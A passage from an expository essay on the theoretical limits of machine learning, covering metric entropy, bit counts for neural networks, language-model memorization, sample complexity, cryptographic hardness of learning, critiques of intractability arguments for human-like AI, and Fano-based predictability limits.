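With *d* inputs, the pieces become small cubes and there are *k*ᵈ tents. (The slope limit now means that the function changes by no more than the largest change in any one input.) For ten inputs and an error just under 0.1, this gives at least 5¹⁰ bits, or about 10 million. We can also find a number of bits that is always enough by cutting the space into cubes of side *e* and rounding the function's value at each centre to a multiple of *e*. Between neighbouring centres, the rounded value rises by one step, falls by one or stays the same, so each cube takes log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6. The 10¹⁰ cubes in this example take about 16 billion bits.

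The number of bits needed for ten inputs is thus between 10 million and 16 billion. The larger number is only two gigabytes, which fits on a phone. For 20 inputs, the lower estimate rises to 12 terabytes and the upper one to 20 million terabytes. Mathematicians call this growth the curse of dimensionality.

Smoothness reduces it. If a class limits the first *r* derivatives of its functions, then a bump of width 1/*k* can be only about *k*^(−*r*) high. Bumps as high as *e* must therefore be at least about *e*^(1/*r*) wide, and there is room for about *e*^(−*d*/*r*) of them. The metric entropy grows at the same rate:

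bits needed ≈ constant × *e*^(−*d*/*r*)

Mao and Xu take this from a theorem by Birman and Solomyak, which measures the error as an average over the whole space. For ten inputs and an error of 0.1, it gives these figures:

| Smoothness *r* | Bits needed, constants aside | Growth in bits when the error halves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000,000,000 | 1,024 times |
| 2 | 100,000 | 32 times |
| 5 | 100 | 4 times |
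| 10 | 10 | 2 times |

The middle column is only a rough guide, because the constants depend on *r* and *d* and can be large. For example, the tents and cubes above differ by a factor of more than a thousand for the same class. The growth rates in the last column are more reliable.

A black-and-white photograph with a million pixels is an input with *d* = 1,000,000. At *r* = 1 and an error of 0.1, the formula gives 10^1,000,000 bits, yet networks that recognize photographs fit on a phone. This is consistent with the theorem because those networks have learned functions from a far smaller class than all functions with a limited slope. The practical question is how small that class is.

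### Why counting parameters misleads

People usually describe a model's size by its number of parameters. That is a poor measure of what the model could represent, and Mao and Xu give an extreme example:

*f*(*x*) = θ₁ cos(θ₂ cos(⌊θ₃*x*⌋))

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down to a whole number. With only three parameters, this formula can come as close as you like to any continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1.

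The construction encodes the whole function in θ₂. If θ₃ is 100, rounding down divides the interval into 100 steps and numbers them from 0 to 99. The inner cosine turns these numbers into 100 values with no simple relation between them. As θ₂ grows, the 100 outer cosines therefore rise and fall at unrelated rates, and eventually θ₂ reaches a value at which they are all close to their target heights. θ₁ then scales the result.

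But matching all 100 heights takes a very large θ₂. If each height has to be right to within about 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, a given value of θ₂ has less than a 1 per cent chance of matching a particular height. Only about one value in 2⁷⁰⁰ matches all 100, so writing down a suitable θ₂ takes roughly 700 bits. Storing the heights directly would take about 660 bits, so the formula reduces the number of parameters but not the storage needed.

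Elbrächter and colleagues discuss the same loophole in older methods, which build a function by adding up a few items from a fixed list, or dictionary, such as waves of different frequencies. Some infinite dictionaries contain a close match for every function, so one item is always enough. But the number that gives its position in the list can be arbitrarily long.

David Donoho's remedy was to let a method that uses *M* items choose them only from the first *M^k* entries of the dictionary, for some fixed *k*. Recording each item's position then takes a number of bits proportional to log *M*. Each coefficient can be rounded to about that many bits without spoiling the result, so the whole description takes about *M* log *M* bits, and the counting argument applies to it.

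This approach, called Kolmogorov–Donoho rate-distortion theory, summarizes a class by its optimal exponent γ*, the largest γ for which the number of bits grows no faster than *e*^(−1/γ). For the smooth functions above, γ* is *r*/*d*. Elbrächter and colleagues prove that no dictionary can do better than γ* under Donoho's restriction. They extend the theory to neural networks by counting the bits for the rounded weights and the pattern of connections. They also find that deep networks reach the optimal exponent for very different classes, including some for which engineers had designed separate dictionaries.

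### Neural networks and the curse of dimensionality

Some theorems seem to show that neural networks escape the curse. Most of them concern ReLU networks, whose units output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Mao and Xu recalculated several of these results in bits. Leaving out logarithmic factors, they found:

| Method and class | Error with *N* parameters | Error shown for *m* bits | Lowest possible error with *m* bits |
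|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials, smooth functions | *N*^(−*r*/*d*) | *m*^(−*r*/*d*) | *m*^(−*r*/*d*) |
| Deep ReLU networks, smooth functions | *N*^(−2*r*/*d*) | *m*^(−2*r*/(3*d*)) | *m*^(−*r*/*d*) |
| Shallow ReLU networks, Barron functions | *N*^(−1/2 − 3/(2*d*)) | *m*^(−1/2 − 3/(2*d*)) | *m*^(−1/2 − 3/(2*d*)) |

Deep networks seem to do far better than polynomials per parameter, with an exponent twice as large, but they can need many more bits for each parameter because small changes to their weights can grow from layer to layer. In the construction that Mao and Xu examined, *N* parameters need about *N*² bits each, or *N*³ in total, which more than cancels the advantage.

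Mao and Xu acknowledge that a different construction might do better, and a better one already existed for functions of a single input with slope at most 1. In *Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks*, Ou, Schenkel and Bölcskei (2024) approximated these functions with deep networks whose weights all stay between −1 and 1, so that rounding does much less damage. The error falls in proportion to 1/*m*, the best rate the entropy limit allows, so deep networks don't have to waste storage on this class. The general bound in the table would give only *m*^(−2/3). With a million bits, ignoring constants, the error is one in a million instead of one in ten thousand.

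Ou and colleagues also worked out how the error depends on the number of bits *b* per weight, for a network with *L* layers of width *W*. Over a wide middle range of *b*, the error is proportional to 1/(*W*²*Lb*), so each extra bit reduces it. Below that range, the weights are so coarse that there are noticeable gaps between the values the network can output. Above it, once *b* exceeds roughly *L* log *W*, extra bits no longer reduce the error. Unlike the formula with cosines, a ReLU network of fixed size has limited accuracy even with infinitely precise weights.

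For a network 1,000 units wide and 100 layers deep, *L* log₂ *W* is about 1,000. Constants aside, a network with the best possible weights would keep improving with extra precision up to about 1,000 bits per weight, far more than the 16 or fewer that developers normally use. Extra depth can also make up for lower precision. Ou and colleagues show how to replace a network with one that computes exactly the same function using *k* times fewer bits per weight. The new network is 16 times as wide and *k* + 2 times as deep, and its total storage grows by at most a fixed factor.

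The last row of the table covers Barron functions, which are roughly weighted sums of ReLU units with a limited total weight. The exponent stays at or above one half for any number of inputs, and people have cited this as evidence that networks overcome the curse of dimensionality. Mao and Xu point out that the class is small. Its metric entropy matches that of functions with smoothness *r* = (*d* + 3)/2, so for 100 inputs it is as small as a class with more than 51 bounded derivatives.

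They conclude that networks have no fundamental advantage over classical methods when one counts bits, and that the real obstacle is "a curse of bit complexity". The limit itself is hard to dispute, because the counting argument covers every method, but that argument can't establish the comparison with classical methods. A small class guarantees that some efficient code exists, but not that polynomials or any other given method will provide one. In 1993 Andrew Barron proved that for a closely related class, no fixed set of *N* basis functions can match the error of a network with *N* units when the number of inputs is large. Elbrächter and colleagues also found that deep networks come near the limit for many classes at once, which is useful to someone who doesn't know in advance which class the problem belongs to.

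### How much language models store

The theorems assume the best possible weights. Researchers have also trained language models on data with known information content to measure how much information the trained models hold.

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented large numbers of people and gave each a random birth date, birthplace, university, employer and other details. The details came from lists of known length, so each person's set amounted to just under 50 bits of information. They trained models of different sizes on biographies of these people and tested how many details the models had learned. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per parameter when each appeared 100 times. Rounding the weights to 8 bits made no difference, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced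 the capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that this is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together. At the same rate, storing a short biography of everyone alive would take nearly 200 billion parameters.

In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, John Morris, Chawin Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained language models on sequences of random tokens, which have no pattern to learn, and measured how far each model could then compress those sequences. As they added data, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Going from 16-bit to 32-bit weights raised this limit only from about 3.5 to 3.8. Models trained on ordinary text memorized particular passages until they reached capacity, then relied more on general patterns.

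One number measures recall of facts such as a named person's employer, while the other measures compression of random strings. In both experiments, though, the models used only a small part of their nominal storage. The theory of Ou and colleagues suggests that better weights could use more of it, but nobody has shown how to find such weights for a language model. Both experiments used models much smaller than today's largest, and the ratio may be different for larger models.

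Even a large correction to a model's storage capacity hardly changes the size of the arbitrary functions it can hold. At 3.6 bits per parameter instead of 16, a trillion parameters could hold any Boolean function of 41 inputs instead of 43. The correction greatly changes how many arbitrary facts, such as people's birthdays, the model can hold, because the storage needed grows only in proportion to the number of facts. But a language model that can search a database doesn't have to store those facts in its weights.

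### One process is not a class

All these bounds apply to a model that must be able to represent any member of a class. If the class has only one member, the bound is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The count leaves out the machinery that turns the stored bits into a function, so with only one target, an engineer can build the answer into the machinery. Kolmogorov complexity prevents this by fixing the machine in advance as a general-purpose computer. Describing a single process then takes some bits, but often very few.

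Rule 30's table takes only eight bits, and the rule is also easy to write as a neural network. If *p*, *q* and *r* are again the left, middle and right cells, with black as 1 and white as 0, and ReLU(*x*) is *x* when *x* is positive and 0 otherwise, then

*s* = ReLU(*q* + *r*) − ReLU(*q* + *r* − 1)

new cell = ReLU(*p* + *s*) − 2 ReLU(*p* + *s* − 1)

For example, if all three cells are black, *s* is 2 − 1 = 1 and the new cell is 2 − 2 = 0, or white, as in the rule's table. Four units with small whole-number weights are enough, and the same four work for every cell at every step.

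A process can look complicated without containing much information. Elbrächter and colleagues use a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to one half, then falls back to 0 at *x* = 1. A network can compute it with three ReLU units. Applying the function to its own output produces a sawtooth whose teeth double in number each time, so 20 applications in sequence produce 524,288 teeth. Elbrächter and colleagues also show that deep networks can approximate the Weierstrass function, a curve so jagged that it has no slope anywhere, with an error that shrinks exponentially as the number of weights grows. A class that contained every equally jagged curve would need vastly more bits.

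The sawtooth also has a shortcut, since 20 rounds are enough for half a million teeth. Nobody knows a similar shortcut for Rule 30, and a counting argument cannot settle whether one exists. Claude Shannon used such an argument in 1949 to show that almost all Boolean functions of *n* inputs need circuits with about 2ⁿ/*n* gates, which is about 3 × 10¹⁷ for 64 inputs. The colour of a particular cell in a ring of 64 after 1,000 steps of Rule 30 is also a Boolean function of 64 inputs, but a circuit that simulates the rule needs only two gates per cell per step, or 128,000 in all, far fewer than a typical function needs. A much smaller circuit might also exist. Nobody has proved that any function that people can write down, and whose answers are easy to check, needs more than a small multiple of *n* gates.

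Storage can still become a problem for Rule 30 if the model has too few steps. A program stores the rule once and reuses it, so running it for longer takes hardly any extra storage. But a network with a fixed number of layers needs look-up tables that grow exponentially with the number of rows each layer covers.

A claim that AI is limited because its models are finite must therefore specify a class of functions and an acceptable error. If the metric entropy of that class exceeds the available storage, no training method will help, and the options are more storage, a larger error or a narrower class. If the target is a single process with a short rule, a small model can represent it, and the difficulty is the computation needed to run the rule. However, training on examples is not guaranteed to find that small model.

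## Checking whether training can find the approximation

Rule 30's table is easy to learn, because a tiny network can hold it and a few rows of the pattern reveal every entry. Most learning problems are harder, and they raise three separate questions:

- Does a network of acceptable size do the job?
- Do the available examples single it out from other networks that fit them equally well?
- Can an algorithm find it in a feasible amount of time?

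Theorems about layers and bits address only whether a suitable network exists. One can exist even if the answer to either of the other two questions is no.

### What examples can settle

A learner that has seen only four rows of Rule 30 is missing the table's entry for 101. Rule 30, which gives white for 101, and Rule 62, which gives black, both fit those four rows. If all 256 rules are equally likely, no method of choosing between these two is right more than half the time.

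David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem extends this to any problem with finitely many possible inputs. Any two learning algorithms have the same expected error on inputs outside their training data when that error is averaged over all possible labellings of the inputs. For yes-or-no labels, even the most elaborate neural network does no better on average than random guessing.

The theorem averages over all labellings with equal weight. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, a full table of labels takes about a million bits, and fewer than one labelling in 2¹⁰⁰ has a description more than 100 bits shorter than its table. Almost all the labellings in the average therefore have no pattern, and the theorem has little bearing on real problems if most labellings that arise in practice are simpler. Grigoryan (2026), in *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization*, interprets the theorem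 as a statement about the need for inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some answers over others that fit the data equally well.

Even if a learner knows that the right answer belongs to a certain class, the class may be too large for the data. The relevant size is again the VC dimension *d*, the most points that the class can label in every way. To get an error of at most *ε* with probability at least 1 − *δ*, a learner needs at least

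N ≥ constant × (*d*/*ε* + (1/*ε*) log(1/*δ*))

examples in the worst case.

For example, suppose that a class can label 1,001 particular points in every possible way, and that coin tosses decide the correct labels. One point turns up 90 per cent of the time, and the other 1,000 share the remaining 10 per cent equally, so each turns up about once in 10,000 examples. After *N* examples, the learner has missed any given rare point with probability 0.9999^*N*, and it can only guess the labels of the points it has missed. Its expected error is therefore at least 0.05 × 0.9999^*N*. This bound is 1.8 per cent after 10,000 examples and doesn't fall to 1 per cent until about 16,000. With ten times as many rare points, the learner would need ten times as many examples.

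The VC dimension of a neural network grows roughly in proportion to its number of parameters. For a billion parameters and an error of 1 per cent, the bound requires about 100 billion examples, ignoring constant factors. In practice, networks often need far fewer examples than such bounds suggest. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on 50,000 small photographs. The networks could fit randomly assigned labels perfectly, but then did no better than chance on new photographs. With the true labels, the same kind of network classified well over 80 per cent of new photographs correctly. The network and the number of examples were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the labels.

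The VC bound assumes the worst labelling in the class and the worst mix of inputs. A learner can do better if the true labelling is one of the simpler ones and the training method favours simple labellings. Suppose some program of 1,000 bits gives the right labels. A program that is wrong more than 1 per cent of the time has at most a 0.99^*N* chance of agreeing with *N* random examples. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs of that length, so after 70,000 examples the chance that any of the inaccurate ones still fits is about 1 in 30,000. The learner can then pick any 1,000-bit program that fits.

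This holds for any number of inputs, so a lack of data is rarely the obstacle when the answer has a short description. But the argument assumes that the learner can search through 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs.

### What samples can miss

The guarantee for short programs also allows errors on rare inputs. In scientific computing, people often want a guarantee for every input, which can take vastly more data. In *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021) studied how well any algorithm can recover a function from its values at *m* points. They considered functions that a neural network with *n* nonzero weights can approximate to within *n*^(−α) everywhere. A larger α means the error bound shrinks faster as the network grows.

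A function that a small network can represent may still take millions of samples to learn. For example, 31 ReLU units can compute a function of ten inputs that is zero everywhere except inside one cube of side 0.2, where it rises to a spike of height 0.1. Three units per input make a one-dimensional tent of height 0.1, and the last unit adds up the ten tents, subtracts 0.9 and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The cube can be in any of 5¹⁰, or about 10 million, places, so 24 bits are enough to record its position. But a learner that has sampled the function everywhere except in that cube has only zeros as data, so it can't tell whether there is a spike, or whether the spike points up or down. To guarantee an error below 0.1 everywhere, it needs about 10 million samples.

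Grohs and Voigtlaender prove that this kind of difficulty persists however large α is, provided the class allows networks with at least three layers. Guaranteeing an error of *ε* everywhere takes at least about *ε*^(−*d*) samples for *d* inputs, so with ten inputs, halving the error multiplies the samples by at least 1,024. If the class doesn't limit depth, the error doesn't shrink like any power of the number of samples. The bound applies to every algorithm that works from samples, including all the usual training methods, and penalizing large weights doesn't remove it.

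Polynomials have no such gap. If polynomials approximate a function at a certain rate, some method can recover the function from samples at the same rate, relative to the number of coefficients. Unlike a network, a low-degree polynomial can't have a narrow spike in one place and stay flat elsewhere. This flexibility is part of what makes networks good at approximation.

The gap is much smaller when the error is averaged over all inputs, because a learner that ignores the spike is wrong on only about one ten-millionth of them. For large α, some method reaches a root-mean-square error of nearly *m*^(−1/2) from *m* samples, however many input variables there are. Ignoring constants, that is about 0.01 from 10,000 samples. Grohs and Voigtlaender warn that such a method might not be fast.

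The theorem applies when the learner knows only that networks can approximate the function well. Extra knowledge, for example that the quantity can't change abruptly, may rule out the spikes. The result matters to an engineer who needs a guarantee about every state of a reactor, but it matters much less for a system that only has to be right most of the time.

### Networks that no algorithm can compute

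In *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022) studied problems such as reconstructing an image from a limited number of measurements, as a medical scanner does. A network is stable if a small change in the measurements causes only a small change in the image. They proved that for some of these problems, accurate and stable networks exist, but no algorithm can compute one to the desired accuracy, even with more data and time.

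How can a network exist if nothing can compute it? The difficulty is that a computer receives real numbers only as approximations. Here is a much simpler problem with the same feature. Find two numbers *x* and *y*, neither of them negative, that satisfy

*x* + (1 + *t*)*y* = 1

and have the smallest possible sum. If *t* is slightly above zero, the best choice is *x* = 0 and *y* just below 1. If *t* is slightly below zero, it is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0. If *t* is exactly zero, both answers are equally good.

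An algorithm can read *t* to any number of decimal places, but it must eventually stop. If every digit it has read is zero, *t* could still be slightly positive or slightly negative, and its output will be wrong by about a half or more in one of those cases. For every exact value of *t*, there is a trivial network that outputs a correct answer, but no algorithm can reliably find that network from approximations of *t*.

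Colbrook, Antun and Hansen show in their preprint *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* that for any whole number *K* above 2, there are problems for which no training algorithm, even a randomized one, can compute a network correct to *K* digits with a probability above one half. For the same problems, an algorithm can get *K* − 1 digits, but only with an unlimited amount of training data, and *K* − 2 digits with a small fixed amount. Someone who needs only two correct digits may therefore have no difficulty with a problem that cannot be solved to four.

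These are again worst-case results. They depend on inputs arbitrarily close to a jump like the one at *t* = 0, so a problem whose real inputs stay away from such jumps can be computable. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020) describes conditions, identified by the same researchers, under which an algorithm can compute an accurate and stable network. Some kinds of imaging from sparse data meet these conditions.

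*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) proves a related theorem about classification. For many simple problems, training a ReLU network with a fixed architecture gives a classifier that is either inaccurate or unstable, although an accurate and stable network exists. The theorem depends on the architecture being fixed, because the accurate and stable network may have a different size or shape.

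### Functions with a secret key

Cryptography provides cases in which a small network exists and a few examples determine it, but probably no learner can find it in a reasonable time. A pseudorandom function has a short secret key, and anyone with the key can quickly compute the function's output for any input. To anyone without the key, the outputs should look random, even after seeing many outputs for inputs of their choice.

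The AES cipher, which protects much of the internet's traffic, is designed to behave in this way. With a 128-bit key, a circuit of tens of thousands of gates can compute the first bit of its output, so a network of modest size can too. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong keys, so 150 examples almost certainly leave only the right one. But the best known attacks are hardly faster than trying every key, which would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion keys a second.

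Nobody has proved that AES is secure, but there is a general construction with a proof that depends on one assumption. It starts from a pseudorandom generator, a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. In the 1980s Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to turn a generator that doubles the length of its seed into a pseudorandom function:

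1. Feed the key to the generator and split the output into a left half and a right half.
2. Keep the left half if the first bit of the input is 0, and the right half if it is 1.
3. Feed that half back to the generator, and use the next bit of the input to choose again.
4. After the last bit, output the half that remains.

An input of 128 bits takes 128 rounds, although there are 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, each with its own random-looking output.

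It follows that no efficient learner can predict the outputs. Suppose one could predict some bit with noticeably better than even odds. We could give it examples from an unknown source and test it on new inputs. If the source were random, the learner would be right half the time. If it did better, we would know the source was the pseudorandom function, but by definition no efficient test can tell the two apart.

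The assumption is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Any one-way function can be used to build a pseudorandom generator. Nearly all cryptographers believe one-way functions exist, but proving it would also prove that P differs from NP, which nobody has done. The hardness applies to a key chosen at random, so it covers almost all keys, unlike a worst-case result.

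Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant used similar assumptions to show that a general method for learning circuits from examples would break cryptography. Their result extends to the constant-depth circuits of TC0. A function can therefore be shallow enough for a transformer to compute in a single pass and still be too hard to learn from examples.

Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, works out what a model should do with data like this. Suppose that a generator stretches a 128-bit seed to a million bits. It can produce at most 2¹²⁸ different strings, so its output has at most 128 bits of entropy. But its time-bounded entropy, the part that remains unpredictable to an observer with limited computation, is close to a million bits. Fortnow considers models whose probabilities can be computed efficiently and are never extremely close to zero. He proves that if such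 a model describes the generator's output at least as well as fair coin tosses do, it must itself be almost indistinguishable from fair coin tosses. The best it can do is to give 0 and 1 equal probability for each next bit.

He sees this as a strength of machine learning. A model that can't identify the cause of an event can still assign it a sensible probability, which is enough for many purposes.

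This is the closest thing to a proof that a simple process can be too hard for a learner to predict. But the learner fails because it lacks a secret. An AI system can read the published description of AES and run it perfectly, yet it still can't predict the outputs without the key. Rule 30 started from one black cell has no secret, so this theorem does not apply to it. It is also unclear how often natural processes contain something equivalent to a secret key. Many have unknown starting conditions, but they also tend to leak information about those conditions, which a good cipher is designed not to do.

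### The claim that human behaviour is unlearnable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, draw a much broader conclusion from the theory of learning. They say they have proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", and that any AI systems built in the near future are therefore "at best decoys".

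They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation *s* with something a person did in it. Her task is to find a program *A*, of at most a given length, such that

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ is the set of suitable ones in situation *s*, and *n* measures the size of the situation's description. If 10 of 1,000 behaviours are suitable, random guessing succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and Ingenia's program must beat that by a margin *ε*(*n*). The margin may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than some power of 1/*n*. Ingenia needs to produce such a program only with a similarly small probability. These requirements are very weak, so a proof that nobody can meet them would be impressive.

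The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 to be intractable under standard assumptions. The input is a source of labelled examples, with a promise that either some short program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The task is to determine which is true. If Ingenia had a method that could learn from any source, she could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program did noticeably better than chance, she would know that the labels were predictable. Her method would thus solve an intractable problem, so under the same assumptions no such method can exist.

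The conclusion is correct for a method that works on every source a program can sample efficiently. But Ingenia only needs a method that works on human behaviour, and such a method could fail on other sources. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies this mismatch as the error. The informal argument uses 𝒟 for the distribution of human situations and behaviours, while the formal proof uses it for an arbitrary distribution.

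Guerzhoy points out that the proof would work equally well if we replaced "human behaviour" with the photographs in ImageNet, a collection that neural networks learned to classify in 2012. It would even imply that nobody can learn to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. One line of code can do this, so the argument can't show that a particular task is intractable.

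Van Rooij and colleagues are also wrong to present their result as a lower bound on the grounds that Ingenia has better conditions than any real engineer. They made her task easier by giving her unlimited examples and a low standard for success, but harder by requiring her method to handle every source.

A Neerlandistiek (2024) report on a talk by van Rooij states the theorem more cautiously, as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This version is much more defensible, but it no longer supports the claim about decoys, because AI developers routinely make such assumptions. Convolutional networks, for instance, are built on the assumption that a pattern means much the same thing wherever it appears in an image.

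Someone could try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour includes the hard cases, since people can carry out algorithms with pen and paper and could encrypt messages with a secret key. Guerzhoy replies that it is unclear whether people carry out arbitrary algorithms, and that learning becomes easier if the data include the intermediate steps. For secret keys, I think a simpler answer is that another human couldn't predict the encrypted messages either. A system can behave like a human by choosing its own key and encrypting messages correctly, without guessing anyone else's key.

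*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) adds the argument from evolution that if no physical process can feasibly produce human-level language, humans must be an exponentially unlikely accident, unless P equals NP. This is a good argument against the claim that human-like cognition is intractable to create by any means, but it is weaker against a claim about learning from recorded behaviour, since evolution didn't work from a data set of what humans do.

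The argument therefore fails at the step from "no method can learn every distribution" to "no method can learn this one". The theorem does not settle whether human behaviour is learnable. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that it is, and nobody has proved it.

### Which algorithms transformers learn

General theorems do not settle what training finds on a particular task, so researchers have to study tasks individually. Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, propose a test of whether a transformer has learned an algorithm or only the statistics of its training examples. They train the transformer on problems up to a certain size, then move to larger ones. The transformer captures the task if the number of extra examples it needs to keep its accuracy at every larger size grows only with the logarithm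 of the size. For example, going from size 100 to size 10,000 may take only twice as many extra examples as going from 100 to 1,000.

They allow these few extra examples because attention tends to spread more thinly over longer inputs, so even a correct method may need some adjustment. If the number of extra examples could grow much faster, the transformer might be relearning the task at each size.

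In their experiments, which increased the size by up to about 300 times, the results were mixed:

| Task | Captured? | Do their bounds explain a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Find an earlier copy of a token and repeat what followed it | Yes | |
| Sort a list | Yes | |
| Find a given string of three tokens | On average, though training runs varied | |
| Parse a sentence with a formal grammar | No | Yes |
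| Find the shortest path through a network | No | No |
| Find the cheapest set of links that cuts a network in two | No | No |

A transformer of unlimited width can represent any function, so any limit on what it learns must come from training. Davidovich and Ringel prove that under one standard idealization of training, such a transformer can't learn a task that takes more than about *T*³ steps to solve for most inputs of size *T*. With a further assumption, which they consider reasonable, they lower the limit to about *T*² and extend it to more realistic training. Roughly, training can't find an algorithm that needs more computation than the network performs in one pass.

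That is consistent with the failure on grammars. But the shortest-path and cutting problems are within the limit, and some of the transformers that failed on them were very deep, so something else must have prevented them from learning these problems. Davidovich and Ringel acknowledge that explaining these failures will take sharper bounds.

They deliberately left out chain of thought, and a language model that can run programs could use a textbook shortest-path algorithm. The failures are still relevant to tasks for which nobody has written an algorithm, since a model can learn those only from examples or its own experiments.

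If training fails to find a good network, the remedy depends on the reason. More examples may reveal a spike, and a different architecture or a chain of thought may help with shortest paths. Neither is likely to help with a well-designed cipher, because the examples already determine the answer and the hard part is finding it. Many forecasting problems are worse, because the record of the past doesn't contain enough information to determine the answer.

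## Measuring how much of the future the past contains

Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin and writes down each result twice, so its output might begin 00110000. Anyone who knows where the pairs start can predict the second symbol of each pair with certainty but can only guess the first, and will be right 75 per cent of the time in the long run. A bigger computer wouldn't help, because the past contains no information about the next toss.

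The entropy rate *h* of a source is the average uncertainty about the next symbol, in bits per symbol, for someone who knows the whole past. For the doubled coin tosses, half the symbols have an uncertainty of 1 bit and the other half have none, so *h* is 0.5.

Fano's inequality, named after the information theorist Robert Fano, turns an entropy rate into a limit on accuracy. Suppose a predictor guesses which of *k* possible symbols comes next, and is wrong a fraction *e* of the time. We can then record each symbol by noting whether the guess was right and, if it was wrong, which of the other *k* − 1 symbols came up. Noting whether the guess was right takes H_b(*e*) bits on average, where

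H_b(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)

is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability *e*. Naming the right symbol takes at most log₂(*k* − 1) bits, and only wrong guesses need it. No code can use fewer than *h* bits per symbol on average, so

*h* ≤ H_b(*e*) + *e* log₂(*k* − 1)

With two symbols the last term is zero. If *h* is 0.5, then *e* must be at least 0.11, so no predictor of any size can be right more than about 89 per cent of the time.

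If each symbol in a binary sequence has an 89 per cent chance of matching the one before, then 0s and 1s are equally common, the entropy rate is 0.5 bits per symbol, and guessing that the last symbol will repeat is right 89 per cent of the time. The doubled coin tosses have the same entropy rate, but the best possible accuracy for them is 75 per cent. With two symbols, the best predictor is wrong at most *h*/2 of the time, so the best possible accuracy for a source with an entropy rate of 0.5 bits can be anywhere from 75 to 89 per cent.

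### The 93 per cent limit on predicting people

Song, Qu and colleagues (2010), in *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, applied Fano's inequality to people's movements. They used mobile phone records, which show the nearest mast at the time of each call, to estimate the highest accuracy any algorithm could achieve in predicting someone's location in the next hour from their earlier locations. Each mast serves a cell of about 3 square kilometres on average. For someone who visits 50 cells and whose record has an entropy rate of 0.76 bits per hour, the inequality gives a limit of 93 per cent, the same figure that Song and colleagues reported across their users.

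Northeastern University's *Human behavior is 93 percent predictable, research shows* (2010) describes a study of 50,000 people over three months, but its title overstates the finding. The 93 percent is only an upper limit on how accurately an algorithm could predict which cell of the network a person's phone will be in, and no algorithm had reached it.

The limit also depends heavily on the length of the time step. Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016), in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, point out that people mostly stay where they are, so with short enough time steps, "no change" is almost always right and the limit approaches 100 per cent for everyone. They analysed location data from 604 participants in a study of students in Copenhagen. With hourly steps and cells about the same size as before, always predicting "no change" was right 88.3 per cent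 of the time. They then removed the waiting time and asked only where a person would go next.

| What is predicted | Accuracy of a simple method | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Location in the next hour | 88.3% ("no change") | 95.5% |
| Next place visited | 39.8% (the place that most often followed this one) | 71.1% |

*Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (2016) also lowers the hourly limit, to between 81 and 85 per cent, by counting only places that a person could reach in time. Under Fano's inequality, each mistake accounts for fewer bits when there are fewer alternatives, so the same entropy rate implies more mistakes.

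The opposite error can also occur, because researchers have to estimate the entropy rate of a person's movements. They use a method based on data compression, which looks for stretches of the record that have occurred before. *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) shows that this estimate is usually too high, especially for short records and people who visit many places. The resulting accuracy limit is then too low, and a good predictor could exceed it.

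Even a perfect estimate would apply only to predictions from that record. Someone who can also see a person's calendar has more information, which can lower the uncertainty but never raise it. The 71 per cent figure is therefore a limit on what anyone can infer from a list of past locations, not on how well an AI system with other data could predict people.

### How much memory good prediction takes

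The entropy rate assumes that the predictor knows the entire past. Let *h*(*m*) be the uncertainty about the next symbol for a predictor that sees only the last *m* symbols. It is never less than *h*, and adding up the differences gives the predictive information:

I = Σ [*h*(*m*) − *h*], summed over *m* = 0, 1, 2 and so on

A predictor needs at least as much memory as the total amount of information the past contains about the future, and often more.

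The physicist James Crutchfield and his colleagues measure how much memory the best possible prediction requires. They treat two pasts as equivalent if both give the same probabilities for every possible future, and they call each group of equivalent pasts a causal state. A predictor needs only the current causal state to predict as accurately as it could from the entire past. The statistical complexity is the entropy of the causal states, which is the average number of bits needed to record the current state.

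| Source | Entropy rate | Predictive information | Causal states | Statistical complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin tosses | 1 bit | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 010101… or 101010…, equally likely | 0 | 1 bit | 2 | 1 bit |
| Same as the last symbol 89% of the time | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits | 2 | 1 bit |
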